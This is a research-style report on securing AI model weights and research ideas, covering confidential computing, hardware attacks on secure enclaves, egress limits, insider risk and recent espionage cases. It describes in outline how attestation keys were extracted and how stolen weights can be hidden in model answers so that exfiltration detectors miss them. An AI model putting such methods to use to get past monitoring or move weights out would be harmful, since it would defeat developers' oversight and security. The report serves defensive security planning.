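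Confidential computing lowers a data centre's output, but researchers have measured losses far below 50 per cent, a level at which few companies would use it. The losses vary a good deal with the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports that an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, produced 4 to 8 per cent less text in confidential mode. The loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once or longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, put the added delay at under 1 per cent for a model of 32 billion parameters with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

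Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses of speed on a rented cloud machine. They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide the loss by the slower speed. Divided by the normal speed, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. The first word of an answer also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive.

| Test | Hardware and task | Output lost, or extra time for training |
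|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, answering, two models | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, answering, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, answering, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, answering, adapted software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

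Asad and Grunseid's tests on the B200, a Blackwell chip, help to explain the spread. The arithmetic runs at full speed, but communication is slower because confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to every command that the processor sends to the accelerator. In one test, a program that sent about 181 separate commands per step took 2.4 times as long as usual, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them together. Better software can therefore remove most of the slowdown on a single chip.

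Encrypting the traffic between chips slows a model down. The effect is small when the model writes long answers, but with answers of 256 tokens an eight-chip system produced about 14 per cent less output. Training, in which the chips exchange data constantly, took 10 to 13 per cent longer, and 24 per cent longer in a low-precision format that developers use to save time.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if the technology looks practical, but they publish the bad results as well as the good ones. A bigger limitation is that they used a single server. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a 2-terabyte model would need at least 11 of them, unless the developer stored the numbers more compactly. Once a model spans several servers, confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between the network and the accelerators' memory, so the data has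 to pass through the processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. For the largest models, and especially for training them, the slowdown could be well above 13 per cent.

Anthropic describes its work on the subject as research and gives the security of weights as one of two reasons for it. Customers' wish for privacy may spread the technology faster than fear of espionage does. Cohere, an AI developer, describes in its *Security Model* a product that hides prompts and answers even from whoever operates the machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. A company that has built such a service already has much of what it needs to protect weights, though it can hide prompts without encrypting the weights.

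### Attacks on the hardware

*AMD SEV-SNP* states the design's main weakness, which is that it relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chips. In today's clouds, the host is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as untrusted.

In October 2025 academics showed how much depends on that trust by attacking recent Intel and AMD server processors (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attack requires physical access to the machine. Its equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the figure for attacks of this kind at around $170,000. The academics extracted the secret attestation-signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then run work on NVIDIA accelerators without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. Two attacks published shortly before,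 WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only with an older type of memory (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*).

The vendors did not dispute the finding. Intel's notice on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. NVIDIA, which learned of the work in June 2025, acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix its current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

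If a key management system trusts any genuine Intel chip, a thief who extracts the attestation signing key from one chip could make his own machine look safe, and the system might send it the key to the weights. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation does not show where a machine is, and proposes a second signature from the cloud provider to show that the machine is in a real data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an endorsement by the organisation responsible for the machine. Chuang and colleagues also mention a stricter remedy, a list of approved individual processors. That suits a frontier developer, which uses a limited number of known sites, much better than the blockchain networks they attacked, which anyone may join with their own hardware. But a list would not stop a technician in an approved building from attacking an approved machine.

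Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that an administrator of the machine could use to undermine the protection on some recent processors. The technology is meant to keep out a hostile administrator, and AMD issued firmware fixes. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to research on how a hostile hypervisor can exploit information that leaks through the processor's observable behaviour. The company classes those techniques as known and out of scope. It does sometimes fix flaws outside its stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a flaw that requires physical access.

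Thiergart and colleagues find the same gap by asking what SL5 would need. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, isolating memory and checking code still depend on the host processor's protected environment, so a weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an NVIDIA accelerator. They want accelerators that can block host access on their own, keep keys where the host cannot read them and resist tampering around the cores and memory. They also note that current chips do not prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host processor.

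RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protecting the isolated environment against physical attack. The vendors say their products do not offer this protection, so for now it has to come from the data centre's guards, locks and staff checks.

### Computing without decrypting

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the weights. A computer without the key can combine E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of the numbers a and b, to get E(a + b) or E(a × b). Running a language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server could run one on encrypted weights and return an encrypted answer. Someone who broke into the server or its chips could then read neither the weights nor the answer.

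Running a model while its weights stay encrypted is difficult because each encrypted multiplication takes far more computing than an ordinary one, and a model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Other functions in the model have to be approximated. Each operation also adds a little random noise to the encrypted number, so the computer must periodically run a computationally heavy procedure to clear the noise before it corrupts the result.

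Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed they need. They gave no measurement of the slowdown, but even a tenfold one would rule the method out, because the same service would need ten times as many accelerators, whereas confidential computing adds an overhead of a few per cent. Homomorphic encryption would also still depend on keys, because someone has to decrypt the answers, and in the simplest arrangement the same key also decrypts the weights.

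### Storing the file for later

A thief who copies encrypted weights can keep them in case they can be decrypted later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several events that might make this possible, including a breach of the key management system, an advance in mathematics and the development of a powerful quantum computer.

Quantum computers threaten older public-key methods much more than the ciphers that normally protect large files. Developers usually encrypt such files with a cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The best quantum attack known would in effect halve the length of an AES key, so breaking a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. But a large enough quantum computer could break the older public-key methods, which let two machines agree on a secret over an open line. The design above uses a public-key method when the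 key system sends the weight key to the server. A thief who stole the encrypted file would therefore also want a recording of that exchange, to recover the key from it if such a computer is built.

NIST published quantum-resistant replacements in 2024, which protect every exchange made after a developer adopts them. Attestation signatures are less urgent, because a future forgery cannot fool a check that has already taken place. Intel (2026) says it was the first chipmaker to add quantum-safe protection for microcode, the lowest-level instructions in its processors, but this does not protect the weights that pass through those processors.

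Nobody knows when such a quantum computer will exist, but the stolen model would lose value quickly in the meantime. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they did earlier, a rival could match the stolen model with about 1/180 of the original computing power after five years and about 1/33,000 after ten. A training run that cost $200 million would then cost about $1.1 million or $6,000, even without cheaper chips. The trend may well not last ten years, so the second figure is only a rough guide. A state that had to wait that long would still gain almost nothing for the AI race, though it might learn the weaknesses of a model that an army still used. Private conversations with the model could stay sensitive for decades, so the case for quantum-resistant encryption is stronger for customers' data than for weights.

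Theft of the key within weeks or months is a much more serious danger. If a developer discovers that someone has copied the encrypted file, it has to destroy every copy of the key before the thief gets one. Re-encrypting its own file with a new key does not protect the stolen copy, because the old key still opens it.

### Who can still take the weights

Ordinary encryption already protects weights from a cloud employee who steals a disk or an intruder who copies a storage account, provided the keys are stored elsewhere. Confidential computing also protects them from someone who controls the server's software, unless that person knows of a flaw in the hardware. This is a large gain because remote attackers usually try to get that control. Confidential computing also lets a developer place its weights on machines it does not own, whether they belong to a cloud provider or a partner abroad.

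Encryption protects weights best when a finished model is serving customers. The program that loads the weights rarely has to change, so the developer can inspect that program thoroughly and approve very few others. But researchers who train a model further or study its inner workings constantly need new programs that read the weights, and every approval creates a risk that a careless or dishonest researcher will leak them.

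Encryption also doesn't protect the weights from someone who controls the rules of the key system. Anyone who can approve programs, or change the list of machines that may receive the key, can give themselves access to the weights. Encryption doesn't stop distillation either, because the model's answers have to leave the machine in readable form.

Encryption leaves attackers fewer methods but does not stop the strongest of them. To read the weights, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone with the right permissions, steal a key, find an unknown flaw in the chips or get a person to the server, and such agencies have long experience of all four.

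## Access controls and limits on data leaving the data centre

Someone who gets past the encryption still has to move the weights out of the data centre, which takes time because the file is several terabytes. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, this makes weights "uniquely defensible". A developer can slow a theft further by limiting how fast data can leave the data centre, and can also allow very few people and programs to read the weights.

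### The arithmetic of a narrow exit

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the limit. Copying two terabytes of model weights takes at least about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, or about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes makes the file four times smaller, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the 231 days to about 58.

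| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if the thief compresses the file fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second (a one-gigabit connection) | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

These times assume that the thief can use all the bandwidth the limit allows. In practice legitimate traffic uses it too, and a thief who crowded that traffic out would soon attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would need more than six years to move the uncompressed file.

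The egress limit has to apply to the whole site. If 10,000 servers could each send out 100 kilobytes a second, someone who controlled all of them could remove 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes. The limit also has to cover the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, which IAPS lists as another way out. It can't stop a person from copying the weights to a disk and walking out with it, so the site also needs guards and locked racks.

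Even a 231-day transfer would not make a stolen model worthless. If better methods still halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a rival could match the model with about half the original computing power by the time the transfer finished, so the theft would still save it that half. The limit helps mainly by giving the developer months, rather than an afternoon, to notice the leak and cut the connection. It helps much less if the developer does not monitor outgoing traffic.

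### Models that have to answer customers

A low limit on outgoing data is hard to combine with a public service, because the model's answers have to leave the data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an average of about 11.6 megabytes a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would block more than 99 per cent of that traffic. A limit high enough to let it all through would let an intruder who controlled the servers steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day by hiding the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

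Rinberg and colleagues' defence checks whether the answers are ones that the model would normally have produced. On an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity, which would stretch the theft from about one day to more than 200. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because they give it as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. On a service that answers millions of people a day, that difference would decide whether a security team could follow up the alarms.

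A later test suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first answer it classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on at least 98 per cent of the streams of normal traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how a developer should combine warnings over time, so this tested one simple way to use their method. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both papers.) The 2026 paper's replacement method raised no false alarms in the experiments. It caught the less well-informed of two simulated attackers every time but often missed the other, who leaked data more slowly and hid it better.

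Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit this channel but cannot close it. The leaks they missed may be too slow to steal a whole model, but they could still carry out a small secret, such as the key to the weights or a short description of a training method. Both teams worked with models of at most about 32 billion parameters, so nobody has yet shown publicly how well such checks work on a frontier model.

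### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

The most detailed public account of controls in use comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and in May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed this level, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes four in some detail.

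The first is multi-party authorisation. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one account therefore cannot open the weights with that account alone.

Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on staff computers, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Code changes in the most sensitive areas need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes so that these requirements do not slow engineers down much.

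The fourth control is an egress limit, which Anthropic called preliminary and for which it published no figure. The company expected the limit to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, so it had not reached that point in May 2025. It reported that setting the limit had an immediate benefit because it forced engineers to find out how data was leaving their systems. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

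A two-person rule works best when few people have access. By the estimate from Dean's workshop, a group of 200 researchers has a 51 per cent chance of including at least one spy or coerced person. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least two is about 16 per cent. In a group of 20, the chance is about 7 per cent for at least one and 0.2 per cent for at least two. Combining a small group with a two-person rule would therefore reduce the danger more than two-hundredfold. But this is close to the best case, because a foreign service could deliberately recruit a second person, and a spy needs no accomplice if a busy colleague approves requests without reading them.

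Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. It excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with similar means.

The ASL-3 standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defines this group more broadly than the name suggests, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not promise protection against the people best placed to steal the weights, although the two-person rule makes theft harder for them. RAND's SL3 does cover an insider with real access, so ASL-3 promised less than SL3 on this point. In a shorter statement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said it would keep improving protection against more sophisticated insiders.

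At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, just within the 5 to 10 per cent forecast in its policy. The company listed reducing exceptions to its own controls among its remaining work. Such exceptions matter because one unmonitored connection can defeat an egress limit that works everywhere else.

### What developers promise, and who has checked

Twelve developers have published frameworks for managing severe risks, including the theft of model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent.

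These scores are weak evidence of whose weights are safest, because security against theft is only one part of one of the four areas that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and they scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Their criticism of the wording still applies to security. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, and several measure their risks against those of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

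Anthropic has also changed its own commitments. In earlier versions of its policy, it acknowledged that a single company might not be able to defend itself against state attackers, according to AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. The third version, from February 2026, includes public security goals, such as "moonshot R&D", and provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports under certain conditions (AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*). The research goal may lead to better defences, but it does not commit the company to a particular level of security by a particular date.

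Independent auditors have checked some of these controls at Anthropic, which holds several security certificates, including ones for the widely used standards SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These standards were not written with AI training in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common standards leave important gaps there. One gap concerns checkpoints, the complete, portable copies of a model that a developer saves during training in case a machine fails. The standards do not adequately specify who may read them. Another concerns the traffic between chips, which is too heavy for the usual inspection tools. Operators must therefore either secure an AI data centre like any other or devise their own measures.

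The independent certifications mostly cover Anthropic's ordinary security measures. The company also reports that outside auditors reviewed its early design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it regularly hires specialists to attack its systems. It does not name the auditors or give their findings, and it mentions no outside test of the egress limit in particular, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of that limit. Few other developers have published this much detail.

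### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026 is far more demanding. They wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American government's general catalogue of security controls, so it sets out only what a developer must add to controls that many high-security organisations already use. It touches ten of the catalogue's families:

- access control
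- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply-chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

The target is 2028 or 2029, and this first version covers only the measures that take longest to arrange. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

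The design places one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it may link offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted lines. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every system that has to read them to train a model, run it or study how it works. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Only tested and signed programs run there, so researchers cannot write and try out new code inside an enclave. Any research experiments that AI models run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on machines with few privileges.

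The rooms follow US government rules for places where people handle secret intelligence. They have continuous walls, shielding against stray radio signals, double interlocking doors and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify an egress limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long a theft must take. Limiting egress works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave. To keep that traffic small, a developer could summarise results inside the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or send out only the plan of an experiment for weaker models to carry out.

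The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer could not sell access over the internet to a model running on it. Thiergart and colleagues can accept this because they expect the most valuable models to justify their cost increasingly by doing research inside the company. Cutting off public access avoids leaks hidden in answers to customers, but only for models that the developer is willing to keep to itself.

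### Links between distant sites

The largest open question is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encrypting devices in a row. For now, the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Data too big for the egress limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

A tight egress limit would make it very hard to train one model at several sites. In the usual method, chips repeatedly exchange updates that contain one number for each parameter, so an uncompressed update can be as large as the model. If the limit makes stealing the model take 231 days, sending one update of that size would also take 231 days. Moving the data on disks would be much faster. A van that takes five hours to deliver 2 terabytes moves about 111 megabytes a second, but the chips would have to work for hours without updates from the other site.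 Thiergart and colleagues mention training with one exchange a day by disk, but call the idea speculative.

The industry is moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time, and warn that attackers can target these links and intercept the traffic. A developer that needs several sites for its largest training run might therefore have to choose between that run and SL5, unless someone shows that the links are safe or finds a way to train with far less communication between them.

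Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government, or whether it can reliably detect when someone has tampered with outside data to sabotage a model. They ask whether a company's own certificate for a secure building is worth as much as a government's.

### Other standards in preparation

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, analyses the threats to AI data centres and suggests general remedies, such as human approval for critical actions, but doesn't set a level of security for developers to reach. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to other work. The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on outgoing data, while SP 800-239 mentions limited gateways as an option for some high-security sites. The comment period for SP 800-239 ended on 25 September 2026.

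RAND has been working on a standard for SL3. A workshop programme from NIST (2026) lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre on 22 July, in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5. Thiergart thought in 2025 that most frontier laboratories were just moving towards SL3, so a standard for that level would be more useful in the short run than one for SL5. None of the talk titles on the programme include SL4, the level meant to defend against ordinary state operations.

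### Which attackers the present measures stop

A laboratory that applies Anthropic's controls throughout should be able to stop hobbyists and lone professionals, who would need to compromise two people and then move a very large file past a monitored exit. Organised criminals are harder to stop because they can attack several accounts at once and search for exceptions to the controls. Anthropic's claim to be well protected against them is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from the company itself. Other developers may be as well protected, but there is less public evidence of it.

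An employee with legitimate access is still a serious danger, because they may open the weights for an honest reason and then copy them while the permission lasts. A low egress limit would help, but Anthropic's was still preliminary when the company last described it in detail. Letting only approved programs read the weights would also help, but researchers constantly need to run new programs.

These measures probably do not stop a state that targets a particular laboratory. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would, and IAPS judges that data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, noting that foreign services often break into high-security government systems too. A low, hardware-enforced limit on data leaving a whole site could stop ordinary state operations, at least for models that a company keeps for its own research, because an intruder working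 from abroad would still need months to get the file out. A top-priority operation could put people inside the building, which the SL5 draft addresses with escorts, the two-person rule and shielded rooms.

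## Insider risk and the protection of research ideas

A limit on outgoing data protects a large file far better than a small one. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take months, but sending out a 20-page description of how to train it (about 60 kilobytes of plain text) would take less than a second. A researcher who remembers the description does not need the network. To protect its insights, a laboratory has to limit who learns them, and then trust or monitor those people.

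### Why ideas are harder to hold than weights

In RAND's 2026 report on the subject, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, the number of staff who need it for their work, where it exists, and how much of it outsiders can infer from the finished product. One insight usually exists in several forms at once, so a thief can copy the code, photograph the design document or get one of its developers to talk. Rivals can also work out some insights without stealing anything, because once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, for example, they know that the idea works.

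The report draws on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The RAND team also held eight longer interviews. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for each of RAND's five grades of attacker, and how well each level of defence would counter them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compared the two sets of scores and used the gaps to adjust the defence levels.

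Their list has 44 methods of attack, 38 of which come from the earlier report on weights. The other six are:

- drawing an employee out in a seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside one
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

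Five of these would be nearly useless for stealing a 2-terabyte file.

The experts worried most about people. They rated human approaches, and the exploitation of careless staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from hobbyists to the strongest states, though the methods differ. An amateur can trick an employee into giving up a password or question someone who has left the company, but only an intelligence service can train an agent for years so that a laboratory will hire him.

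The ratings are opinions about what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as a speciality, while three specialised in attacks through people. The general conclusion does not depend much on which experts were chosen, though, because a secret that someone can explain in conversation is open to more attackers than a file behind several layers of encryption.

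### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are cumulative, and each also assumes suitable protection for the weights. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Examples of new measures | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important computers; systems that detect intruders | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted disks; security training; a set procedure for people who leave | Little |
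| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement; background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour | No personal devices for research; random checks of desks and equipment |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; a unique mark in each copy; soundproof rooms | Limits on foreign travel; a duty to report certain relationships; searches on leaving |
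| ISL5 | Government-style vetting; one compartment per person for the most sensitive work; rooms built to the standard for secret intelligence | No remote work; possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reach ISL3 and still look like a normal company, since defence contractors already do much the same. Reaching ISL4 or ISL5 would change what it is like to work there and might require the government's help.

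The experts agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the physical measures at higher levels. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential against a foreign state.

### A planted employee at ISL2, ISL4 and ISL5

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work needs. RAND illustrates it with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. RAND's Dr Chen is honest, but suppose a foreign intelligence service had planted her.

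In a company with no compartments, she could ask a colleague in a chat channel and receive the whole recipe.

At ISL2 she cannot open the training team's files. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a short summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. She learns much less this way, but the barrier rests on habit and managers' judgement. If she makes friends on the training team, one of them may explain the rest over lunch, and the company would have no record of it.

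At ISL4 two members of the training team have to approve her request. The summary they send leaves out the techniques and carries a mark unique to her copy. Her computer tags any document she makes from it and blocks attempts to move that document. The training team's files have their own encryption keys, so someone with complete control of the data team's servers still could not read them. She can still steal the data team's secrets, and if she retells them in her own words, the mark in the document will not identify her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that a company at this level would still find it hard to detect a planted employee.

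At ISL5, a foreign agent would first have to pass the kind of vetting that governments use for secret work. If she passed, she would not know who was on the training team. Her request to the team would go through an office whose staff cannot see technical material. Two researchers would prepare the answer, a security officer would check it, and someone would hand it over on a disk. Her employers abroad would need another agent or another break-in for every compartment they wanted to read.

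Compartments do much more to limit the damage a spy can do than to keep spies out. If the 200 researchers of Dean's workshop were divided into ten equal compartments, the chance of a spy among them would still be 51 per cent. But if a spy could then learn only the secrets of their own compartment, instead of all the laboratory's secrets, the expected share that spies could learn would fall from 51 per cent to about 7 per cent.

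Real compartments would do worse than this, because some people have to combine the work of different teams, and a foreign service would concentrate on recruiting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that limiting each person to one compartment is particularly challenging in AI research, because researchers often need ideas from several areas at once.

### Google: the Ding case

The clearest proven theft of AI secrets by an insider happened at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material to benefit China. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop, reports that the material included designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI.

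Sources differ on when he began. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) dates the start to 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer. The indictment dates his uploads to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to prosecutors, Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023, about a year and a half after the first one, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Axios notes that Google had invested in counter-espionage for years.

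Ding copied documents in bulk, which left records that investigators could find later. An engineer who memorised one good training technique and described it to a friend in Beijing would have left no such records. Convictions therefore probably overrepresent thefts of bulkier, less valuable material, and they are weak evidence of how often ideas small enough to memorise leak.

### OpenAI: the 2023 intrusion and the shared repository

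In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI told Reuters, whose report appeared in The Indian Express, that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is reassuring about the weights, but it also means that a planted employee could have read details of the company's leading model without hacking anything. After the intrusion Aschenbrenner sent some board members his 2023 memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

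OpenAI's code storage raised a similar concern. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters in November 2026 that it had stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much code. Outside researchers who broke into some of OpenAI's systems in July 2026 also reached the repository.

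OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as the weights. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have restricted access to its most important secrets and still left a great deal of useful engineering open to all its programmers. On RAND's scale, only the separate repositories would count as compartments.

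### OpenAI: the hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The room was used for confidential technical, commercial and strategic discussions, according to the criminal complaint described in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. The company installed a camera, which filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025, looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day security staff found a second recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

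The indictment of 27 October accuses the engineer in the OpenAI recording case of intercepting oral communications, but not of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. In an earlier filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to advance his own business, help a foreign government, or both (quoted in Khaleej Times, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026).

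In November, prosecutors made further allegations in a filing described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them containing discussions of what may be trade secrets. They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings made over three weeks.

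No court has convicted him. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, that he has cooperated with investigators, and that he is an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. In October, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. He was evidently released later, because by early December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

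OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he did not need such access. A transcript of 160 hours of talk is roughly 1.4 million words, or about 9 megabytes. Even with transfers limited to 100 kilobytes a second, sending it would take about a minute and a half. Carrying a recorder out of the building avoids the limit altogether.

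The case also bears on the experts' disagreement about physical security. RAND puts individual insiders in the third grade of attacker, but adds most of its measures against hidden devices, such as scanning for unknown radio signals, only at ISL4. The alleged recorder was a crude device wrapped in toilet paper. If a lone employee could use it to record executives for three weeks, companies need some of those measures well before they face a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

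The alleged preparations match another of RAND's warnings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an AI assistant with access to a company's files may show employees information they could not open themselves. According to the court papers, Alfozan asked an internal AI tool which meetings would take place in a particular room and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. It is unclear whether the tool gave him anything he was not entitled to see, but such a tool could still spare a spy much of the slow and noticeable work of asking colleagues.

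### What laboratories do now

Laboratories already restrict some projects to named groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relayed a Financial Times report in July 2025, describes "information tenting", under which employees may work only on projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, employees with access could discuss it only with each other. The company also introduced biometric locks and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection.

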